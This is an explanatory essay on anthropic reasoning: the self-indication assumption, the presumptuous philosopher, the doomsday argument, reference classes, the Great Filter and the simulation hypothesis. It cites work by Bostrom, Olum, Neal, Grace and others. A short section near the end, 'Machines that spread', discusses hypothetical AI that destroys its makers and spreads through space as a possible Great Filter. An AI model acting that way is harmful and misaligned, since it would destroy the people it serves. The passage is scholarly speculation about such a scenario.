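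They also change the story so that a penalty on size can't help. In 2200, the physicists are choosing between T3 and T4, which describe universes of the same size. Observers are a trillion times denser in T4, but civilizations are so rare under both theories that we should not expect to see another one. Ćirković's earlier version also compared densities, of $10^{24}$ and $10^{36}$ observers per cubic megaparsec (a cube about 3.3 million light-years on each side). He noted that the higher figure would put more than $10^{15}$ observers in each inhabited planetary system, which is wildly implausible. The joint version avoids this by making observers sparse under both theories.

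The philosopher bets the physicists on T4. They will pay him $1,000 if he is right, and he will pay them $10,000 if he is wrong. The experiment favors T3, and he loses. Although the experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, he still thinks T4 is more probable, by a factor of a million, and he accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković say he is "making a fool of himself".

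The philosopher would not go on betting indefinitely. If he lost a second time, he would be 20,000 dollars poorer and would consider the two theories equally likely, so he would refuse a third bet. The story also has him lose the first bet, an outcome he gave only about a one in a million chance. Imagine many universes, half matching T3 and half matching T4, in which all philosophers in his position make the first bet. They lose in about half of the universes, but almost all of the philosophers win, because nearly all of them live in the crowded universes. A believer in SIA cares about the share of philosophers who win, while a critic replies that the story has only one universe, which is as likely to match T3 as T4. The bet therefore makes SIA look foolish but is not a neutral test of it.

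A modified penalty could block the philosopher's conclusion in both stories. Bostrom and Ćirković's OLUM\*-prior lowers a theory's probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, instead of the size of the universe it describes. They reject this prior because it is as unjustified as the size penalty and, more importantly, because it cancels SIA.

The difference is clear in the earlier example, in which known risks give a short human future a probability of 10% and a long future would have a thousand times as many people. Suppose, for simplicity, that humans are the only observers. Both futures take place in the same universe, so a penalty on size affects them equally. A penalty on observers makes the long future a thousand times less probable from the start:

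| Probability of the short future | With a penalty on size | With a penalty on observers |
|---|---|---|
| From known risks | 10% | 10% |
| After the penalty | 10% | 99.1% |
| After existence (SIA) | 0.01% | 10% |
| After birth rank | 10% | 99.1% |

Olum's original suggestion preserves his answer to the doomsday argument but doesn't rule out the presumptuous philosopher's bet on T4. The modified penalty does, but it also restores the doomsday argument in full.

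One could try to apply the penalty only to rival laws of physics, not to different histories under the same laws. This would block the philosopher's conclusion and preserve much of Olum's cancellation. But some of our uncertainty about the future is uncertainty about physics. If we don't know whether the laws of nature allow travel between the stars, the penalty would apply to the laws that allow it, and part of the doomsday shift would return. The rule would also need a justification beyond its convenience.

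### Giving up SIA

Bostrom's own theory, which uses neither SIA nor a penalty, replaces observers with observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's experience. You reason as if your present moment were a random sample from a reference class of moments, and the class can change with what you know. The philosopher gets no extra factor for T2, so his odds stay even. If your class today contains only moments of people who know that they are among the first hundred billion or so humans, then you were certain to have a low birth rank whether humanity ends early or late, and your rank is no evidence of an early end. Bostrom and Ćirković don't claim that everyone must use this class, but they conclude that the doomsday argument is inconclusive because it depends on a choice of class that we are free to reject.

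That freedom has limits, because in a large enough universe every possible misleading result will occur for some observer, even with careful measurements. Bostrom therefore needs a class that includes people whose evidence differs from ours. He can then say that most people in the class are not misled, so we probably aren't either. If the class included only people with exactly our evidence, our data would be equally certain under every theory on which anyone has it.

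Neal's more basic objection is to Bostrom's comparison of choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgment about who counts. Neal thinks it unreasonable for such a judgment to affect how likely we think human extinction is. Adelstein's argument about an Adam who doesn't know his birth rank is a further problem for reference classes that change with a person's knowledge.

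SSA with a fixed reference class can be as presumptuous as SIA. Suppose the philosopher rejects SIA and then learns that he is among the first $10^{24}$ observers in the universe. This was certain under T1 but had a one in a trillion chance under T2, so he now favors T1 by a trillion to one, again without an experiment. If he accepted SIA, he would give the two theories even odds. The LessWrong essay *the unpresumptuous philosopher* makes this point with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides how many times someone wakes without remembering earlier awakenings. Both assumptions lead to extreme confidence at some stage of the problem, so the essay concludes that extreme confidence can't count against only SIA.

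Carlsmith's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), concludes that SIA is better than SSA and that the philosopher's verdict is a bullet we should "consider biting". This is reasonable for someone who finds SSA's predictions about dice and deer worse than the philosopher's confidence in T2. However, SSA needs information about your position to produce such confidence, while SIA produces it from your existence alone.

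### Using all of your evidence

Neal abandons both assumptions and uses a method he calls full non-indexical conditioning. You take everything you remember, however trivial, and ask how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. You leave out the further fact that this person is you. If each observer has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, a theory with *n* observers gives a probability of about *n*ε that someone has them. Theories therefore gain in proportion to how many observers they predict, as under SIA, but you don't have to choose a reference class.

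Neal illustrates this with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. You are one of them, and you toss a coin and get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects would rise from 5% to 6.9%. If you also include all the personal details that distinguish you from other people, it rises to 9.5%, and the probability of a single subject falls to about 0.5%. You get the same result by reasoning that you were more likely to be recruited for a larger experiment.

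The method also blocks the doomsday argument. Your memories include roughly when you were born, and people born thousands of years from now could not have those memories. Your existence is therefore equally probable whether humanity's future is long or short.

In discussing the presumptuous philosopher, Neal distinguishes theories that differ in the density of observers from theories that differ in the size of the universe. He accepts the philosopher's reasoning about density, which is the case that Bostrom and Ćirković thought most damaging. He thinks we can draw no clear conclusion about size, because intuitions are unreliable in such extreme thought experiments. His method departs from SIA if a universe is large enough to contain duplicates of you. If ε were $10^{-30}$, there would be a one-in-a-million chance under T1 that someone with your memories exists, and under T2 it would be almost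 certain. The philosopher's odds would then be a million to one instead of the trillion to one that SIA gives. Neal sets such universes aside for most of his argument.

Olum defends his answer about density by imagining pairs of companions who share all their information and should therefore agree. Suppose there are two kinds of observer, X and Y. Theory A has ten of each, and theory B has ten X's and a thousand Y's. As many observers as possible are paired with one of the other kind, and everyone starts with even odds on the two theories. An X was certain to have a companion under either theory, so her odds stay even. A Y with a companion was certain to have one under A but had only a one in 100 chance under B, so if he uses SSA with Y's as his reference class, he favors A by a hundred to one. The companions then disagree despite having the same information. SIA multiplies the Y's odds on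 B by a hundred, which brings him back to even odds, so the companions agree.

They can also agree under SSA if both use a reference class containing X's and Y's. Both would then favor A by about 50 to one. Neal objects that you would need to know everyone you ought to agree with before you could choose your class. His test therefore counts against narrow classes but does not refute SSA with a broad one.

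Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, add back the information that Neal leaves out. Their full indexical conditioning asks how probable it is that an observer called Alice exists, with all her memories, and that she is the one selected from the whole population. If there are *M* observers, with *M* at least one, this gives

$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected})=\epsilon M\times\frac{1}{M}=\epsilon$$

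The population size cancels out, so the philosopher's odds stay even. Alice's existence is evidence only against theories on which there would probably be no observers.

They apply this to the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Suppose Alice knows so little that she considers every power of ten between $10^{-30}$ and one equally likely. She starts out 10% confident that the chance is above one in a thousand. Under Neal's method, her existence alone raises this to 99.9%, even if she has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. Brewer and colleagues regard this as another form of the presumptuous philosopher's mistake, and their selection step removes it.

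Neal had considered a similar method and rejected it because it seemed to give each observer a unique "essence" in addition to their memories. Brewer and colleagues replace the essence with a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe contains *M* observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use the program, so gives each a chance of 1/*M*. This makes the selection step easier to understand, but it assumes exactly one user however many observers exist. Olum would say that this guarantees there is a user, even though we are trying to find out how many observers there are.

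The doomsday argument still applies to Alice under this method. Her memories include her birth rank, and each possible history has only one person with that rank. The probability that she exists is therefore ε whether the future is short or long, and selecting her from all *N* humans contributes a factor of 1/*N*. With Olum's figures, her probability of a short future rises from 10% to 99.1%. Brewer and colleagues accept the 1/*N* factor and call it "relatively modest", but in this example it favors the short future by a thousand to one.

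Brewer and colleagues also accept some of its odder results. If Alice knows she is the last human alive, she should lower her estimate of how many people lived before her, though they add that she could hardly know this and would have much better evidence about the past. Someone from Monaco who knew nothing about the populations of countries should think it 75% likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. They compare this to an unlucky sample, which can mislead anyone using a sound statistical method. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) objects that penalizing theories for each distinguishable observer leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. Brewer and colleagues grant that solipsism best fits the fact of being a conscious human, but they consider this fact only weak evidence.

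Their most ambitious claim is that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. This seems false for the doomsday argument. Suppose Alice starts with a 10% probability that humanity's future is short, and knows that there are $10^{30}$ aliens, whose number has nothing to do with that future. If she is selected from all humans, the odds of a short future rise by a factor of a thousand, which brings its probability to 99.1%. If she is selected from all observers, the total is practically the same whether the future is short or long, so the probability stays at about 10%. Yet both classes contain every human, so both should be large enough for a question about how many humans there will be.

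## What does the assumption imply about humanity's survival?

If SIA is right, the risk of extinction depends only on the actual dangers. Olum finds this intuitive, because the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth should not depend on what the impact would do to humanity. But he notes in a footnote that because SIA favors theories with many observers, we might expect to live in a galaxy with many intelligent species, and as far as we know we don't. He suggests that the number of species in each galaxy may matter less than how much the universe expanded during inflation, a period of extremely rapid growth at its beginning. A universe that expanded more has more galaxies, so it could have more observers even if most galaxies are empty.

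### Why don't we live in a large civilization?

In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), Olum describes a related puzzle that doesn't require SIA, only SSA applied to people who exist now. Most versions of inflation imply an infinite universe, which contains civilizations of every size that physics allows. Some of these began billions of years before ours, and typical estimates of the time needed to colonize a galaxy are much less than a billion years.

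Our galaxy has about $10^{11}$ stars. If 1% of them have a planet suitable for colonization, and each planet holds $10^{10}$ people, a civilization that fills its galaxy has $10^{19}$ people. Olum supposes that only 10% of existing civilizations are this large and that the rest have $10^{10}$ people, like ours. Then only about one person in $10^8$ lives in a small civilization, yet we live in one. That fraction could be even smaller, because some civilizations might spread to millions of galaxies or use most of the energy of each star.

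Olum considers ten explanations for the puzzle. He argues that we shouldn't give up this kind of reasoning altogether, because in an infinite universe some unlucky civilization gets misleading results from every experiment. Unless we assume that we are fairly typical, we could never reject a theory on the evidence. Counting civilizations instead of people would remove the puzzle, but we don't reason this way about galaxies. Dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, yet nobody is surprised that we live in a large one, because large galaxies contain most of the stars. Counting everyone who ever lives makes the puzzle worse, because large civilizations tend to keep growing.

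One objection is that only small civilizations may wonder about their size, so we could not have been in a large one while asking this question. Olum replies that civilizations that have measured a particle's mass no longer wonder about it either. If we excluded them too, we could learn nothing about the particle's mass from our own failure to find it.

The other explanations concern the universe and its civilizations. The universe might be finite, but with Olum's figures it could then contain only about ten civilizations. Interstellar colonization might be impossible for some unknown reason. We might be a lost colony of a larger civilization, although civilizations that stayed united would grow faster and hold most of the people. Advanced civilizations might each consist of a single mind, or almost all civilizations might destroy themselves. These last two explanations work only if there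 are almost no exceptions, because if even one civilization in a billion were large, the large ones would hold about half of all people.

Olum thinks the most reasonable answer is that several obstacles act together. Perhaps 10% of civilizations survive nuclear war, 10% of those survive nanotechnology, 10% of the survivors remain separate individuals, and 10% of those choose to colonize. Nine such steps would leave one civilization in a billion. He admits that even this is "somewhat of a stretch".

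SIA would remove much of the puzzle, though Olum doesn't pursue this in the paper. His theory, on which 10% of civilizations are large, has about $10^8$ times as many people in a given volume of space as a theory on which none are. SIA therefore raises the probability of his theory relative to the second by that factor, and finding ourselves in a small civilization lowers it by about the same factor. We would still be unusual, but we would have no reason to abandon the theory.

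Ćirković proposes a different solution. Ćirković, in *Too Early?* (2005), argues that almost no civilizations have become large *so far*, because the universe used to be more hostile to life. It had fewer of the heavy elements that form planets like ours, and more gamma-ray bursts, explosions that can destroy life across much of a galaxy. In his simplest model, the chance that a small civilization has become large by time *t* is

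$$p(t)=p_0\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the chance it eventually approaches and τ measures how long the hostile conditions last.

The idea is plausible, but bringing a $p_0$ of 10% down to one in a billion requires a τ about 100 million times the time since galaxies formed. That is billions of billions of years, while the changes Ćirković describes took billions. However, he also allows for several difficult steps in a row, and eight steps would be enough if each had a τ ten times the time since galaxies formed. This is close to Olum's own proposal of many obstacles acting together.

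### The universal doomsday argument

Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2006), apply the doomsday argument to an infinite universe. In such a universe, every history that physics allows happens infinitely often, so countless civilizations have had the same history as ours up to now. Some of them are about to end and others are about to spread. Under SSA, before we consider our birth rank, we should expect to be in a long-lived civilization because most people are. Our low birth rank then lowers that probability by exactly as much as SSA had raised it. The chance that our civilization is short-lived therefore equals the fraction of civilizations that are short-lived.

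This is Olum's earlier cancellation with actual people in place of possible ones. It defeats the doomsday argument about humanity, but nobody knows what fraction of civilizations are short-lived, and our position in our civilization's history is evidence about that. If long-lived civilizations were common, very few people would be as early in their civilization's history as we are. We should therefore think most civilizations are short-lived and ours probably is too. Knobe and colleagues call this a "universal doomsday".

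The argument mainly concerns dangers that many civilizations share. It gives us a reason to suspect, for example, that solar systems like ours generally contain more asteroids than we have detected. It gives no reason to think that a particular asteroid is heading for the Earth, since that asteroid's orbit has nothing to do with the fate of other civilizations. Likewise, we should worry less about whether a certain nearby star will explode than about whether supernovas are deadlier than we believe.

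Gerig accepted the conclusion in 2012 but found a flaw in the calculation. Knobe and colleagues had updated their estimate of the fraction as if it were the probability that our own civilization is short-lived. Gerig argued that one should instead give a probability to each theory about the fraction and update those. He then worked out the consequences with two of the original authors. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, let *f* be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived and *R* the number of times larger these become. If there are many civilizations, the chance that a randomly chosen person is as early as we are is

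$$P(\text{early}\mid f)=\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

Suppose every value of *f* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Our chance of long-term survival is then 50% before we consider our position, and afterwards it is

$$P(\text{survival}\mid\text{early})=\frac{1}{\ln R}-\frac{1}{R-1}$$

If long-lived civilizations are a million times larger, our chance of long-term survival is about 7%. The traditional doomsday argument, starting from the same 50%, gives a chance of one in a million. The universal version is milder because it allows for universes where some civilizations survive and others don't. Our early position favors a universe where one civilization in a hundred survives over one where one in ten does, but only by a factor of about ten, and we have some chance of surviving in both. The traditional result returns if we assume that either all civilizations survive or none do.

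SIA restores the 50%. It multiplies the probability of each *f* by the average number of people per civilization, which is proportional to 1 + *f*(*R* − 1), and so

$$P(f\mid\text{early})\;\propto\;\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}\times\bigl[1+f(R-1)\bigr]\times P_{\text{prior}}(f)\;=\;P_{\text{prior}}(f)$$

Without SIA, the result depends heavily on what we assume about the threats. The table gives four of the models. In the first two, the fraction of civilizations that survive each threat is equally likely to have any value. In the last two, each threat destroys half of the remaining civilizations, and the number of threats is uncertain but averages about three.

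| Threats | Size ratio *R* | Survival before considering our position | Survival afterwards, without SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A million | 50% | 7% |
| Two | A million | 25% | 1% |
| Unknown number, Gaussian prior | A billion | 40% | 2% |
| Unknown number, exponential prior | A billion | 40% | 0.0004% |

(The paper prints about 80% for the last two priors, but its formulas give about 40%.)

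The last two rows differ greatly because there might be very many threats. Under the exponential prior, each additional threat makes the total three quarters as probable and halves the chance of surviving them all. Thirty threats have a prior probability of about one in 22,000, but only one civilization in a billion would survive them. About half of the people in such a universe would be in a position like ours, compared with about two in a billion if half of all civilizations survived, so the doomsday argument strongly favors the universe with thirty threats. The Gaussian prior makes such large numbers of threats far less probable. In every row, SIA would return the probability of survival to its starting value.

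Both papers leave SIA out of their calculations, but that doesn't amount to rejecting it. Knobe and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would cancel "all forms of doomsday argument", but they set it aside as controversial because of the presumptuous philosopher. Gerig and colleagues write in 2013 that they disagree among themselves about SIA, without saying who holds which view. Neal had earlier inferred that Olum came to doubt it, but Olum doesn't say so in any of these papers.

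Gerig's own 2012 version shows that a weaker form of SIA would not be enough. With his finite pool of possible people, your existence no longer favors long-lived civilizations once there are so many civilizations that you would almost certainly exist whether they were long-lived or not. In his example, civilizations are all the same size, either ten people or a million, and there is either one civilization or a vast number. Someone in room 7 who starts with equal probabilities for the four combinations should be 99.999% confident that there are many civilizations and that all of them are small.

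### If the sky is silent

SIA cancels the universal doomsday argument if the number of civilizations doesn't depend on their fate. But it also favors universes in which more civilizations reach our stage, which makes the absence of visible aliens a bad sign for our survival. The economist Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will produce a civilization that spreads through space. The unlikely step could be behind us, such as the origin of life, or still ahead.

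Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, argues that SIA makes a filter ahead of us more likely. A simplified example in Grace's essay *SIA doomsday* has three planets and three stages of life, with humanity at the second stage. Only one planet reaches the third stage, because we see no sign of others, and the filter is equally likely to be in any of three places:

| Position of the filter | Planets reaching stages 1, 2 and 3 | Total over all stages | Planets at our stage |
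|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3 |

SIA first gives the three possibilities weights of 3, 5 and 7. Learning that we are at the second stage changes these to 1, 1 and 3. The probability that the filter lies ahead is then 60%, up from one third before applying SIA. With a million planets instead of three, a filter ahead would be almost certain.

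The cancellation fails here because the possible worlds differ in how many people are in our position. In the original doomsday argument, a short human future and a long one both contain exactly one person with your birth rank. In Grace's example, a late filter leaves three planets at our stage and an early one leaves only one, so knowing our stage doesn't remove all of the advantage SIA gives to the world with more people.

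Grace's summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, extends the conclusion to Neal's method, which also favors worlds with many people like us. SSA can lead to a similar conclusion, depending on the reference class, because a late filter makes people at our stage a larger share of the total. Hanson had used self-indication to help explain why time has a direction, but in *Very Bad News* he accepted that it implies doom if there is a Great Filter.

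How bad this news is depends on how strong a late filter could be. If we were sure that at least one in ten civilizations at our stage reaches the stars, SIA could not imply that most of the filter is ahead of us. It would instead imply that civilizations are about as common as they can be without making the silence too surprising, which is roughly the estimate in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. The argument needs some initial probability that nearly all civilizations at our stage fail, though SIA can magnify even a small one. The filter also need not be extinction, because if interstellar travel is impossible, humanity could last a very long time on Earth without anyone elsewhere noticing.

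### Machines that spread

A reader commenting on Grace's summary also concludes that AI should worry us less relative to other dangers. A late filter has to stop civilizations from spreading visibly. A nuclear war could do that, but an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space for energy and materials should be about as visible as they would have been. The lack of visible civilizations is equally strong evidence against a future in which humans spread, so it gives no reason to think a good human future more likely than a takeover by such an AI.

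Garrett (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, takes the opposite view of AI, proposing that it ends civilizations before they can settle several planets, typically within 200 years of their becoming technological. To explain why we see no signs of other civilizations, such an AI would also have to perish or fail to spread in almost every case.

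If an AI did spread at close to the speed of light, it would arrive soon after the first visible sign of it, and there might be no observers left in the regions it had transformed. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models this kind of spread, including by machines that copy themselves and make the places they reach uninhabitable. In this model, if the machines move at a tenth of the speed of light and first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had launched them.

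Kipping thinks SIA indirectly supports such a process. Without it, SIA leads us to expect a crowded universe, which our observations seem to contradict. Suppose that observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, the rate at which galaxies launch the machines. The number of observers who exist now is then proportional to

$$\lambda e^{-k\lambda}$$

where *k* depends on the machines' speed and starting time. If λ is low, few observers arise, and if it is high, the machines have left them little room. The weighting peaks when the machines have filled about 63% of the universe.

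Kipping warns that other mechanisms could also explain the silence. His peak also depends on fixing the share of civilizations that launch the machines. If that share is uncertain, SIA favors universes where it is very small, since they can hold more civilizations without filling up. Something would then have to prevent almost every civilization from launching any machines, which brings back Grace's late filter.

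### Simulated people

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* also raises the possibility that SIA should make us think we live in a computer simulation. Suppose one civilization in a million gets past the filter and runs ten million simulations of histories like ours, so that there are ten simulated histories for every original one. If simulated people count as observers, SIA favors this world by 11 to 1 over one with the same number of original civilizations and no simulations. A civilization with the resources of a galaxy might run far more simulations, so even a few survivors could outweigh the extra people that a late filter leaves at our stage. In a discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a modeler reports that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations like us.

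This weakens Grace's inference but offers little comfort. A simulated humanity would last only as long as someone kept the simulation running, and what it saw in the sky would be poor evidence about the real universe. The possibility of a late filter should still affect what we do. Our efforts to avoid extinction may change little outside the simulation if we are in one, but otherwise they could determine whether our civilization ever leaves its planet.
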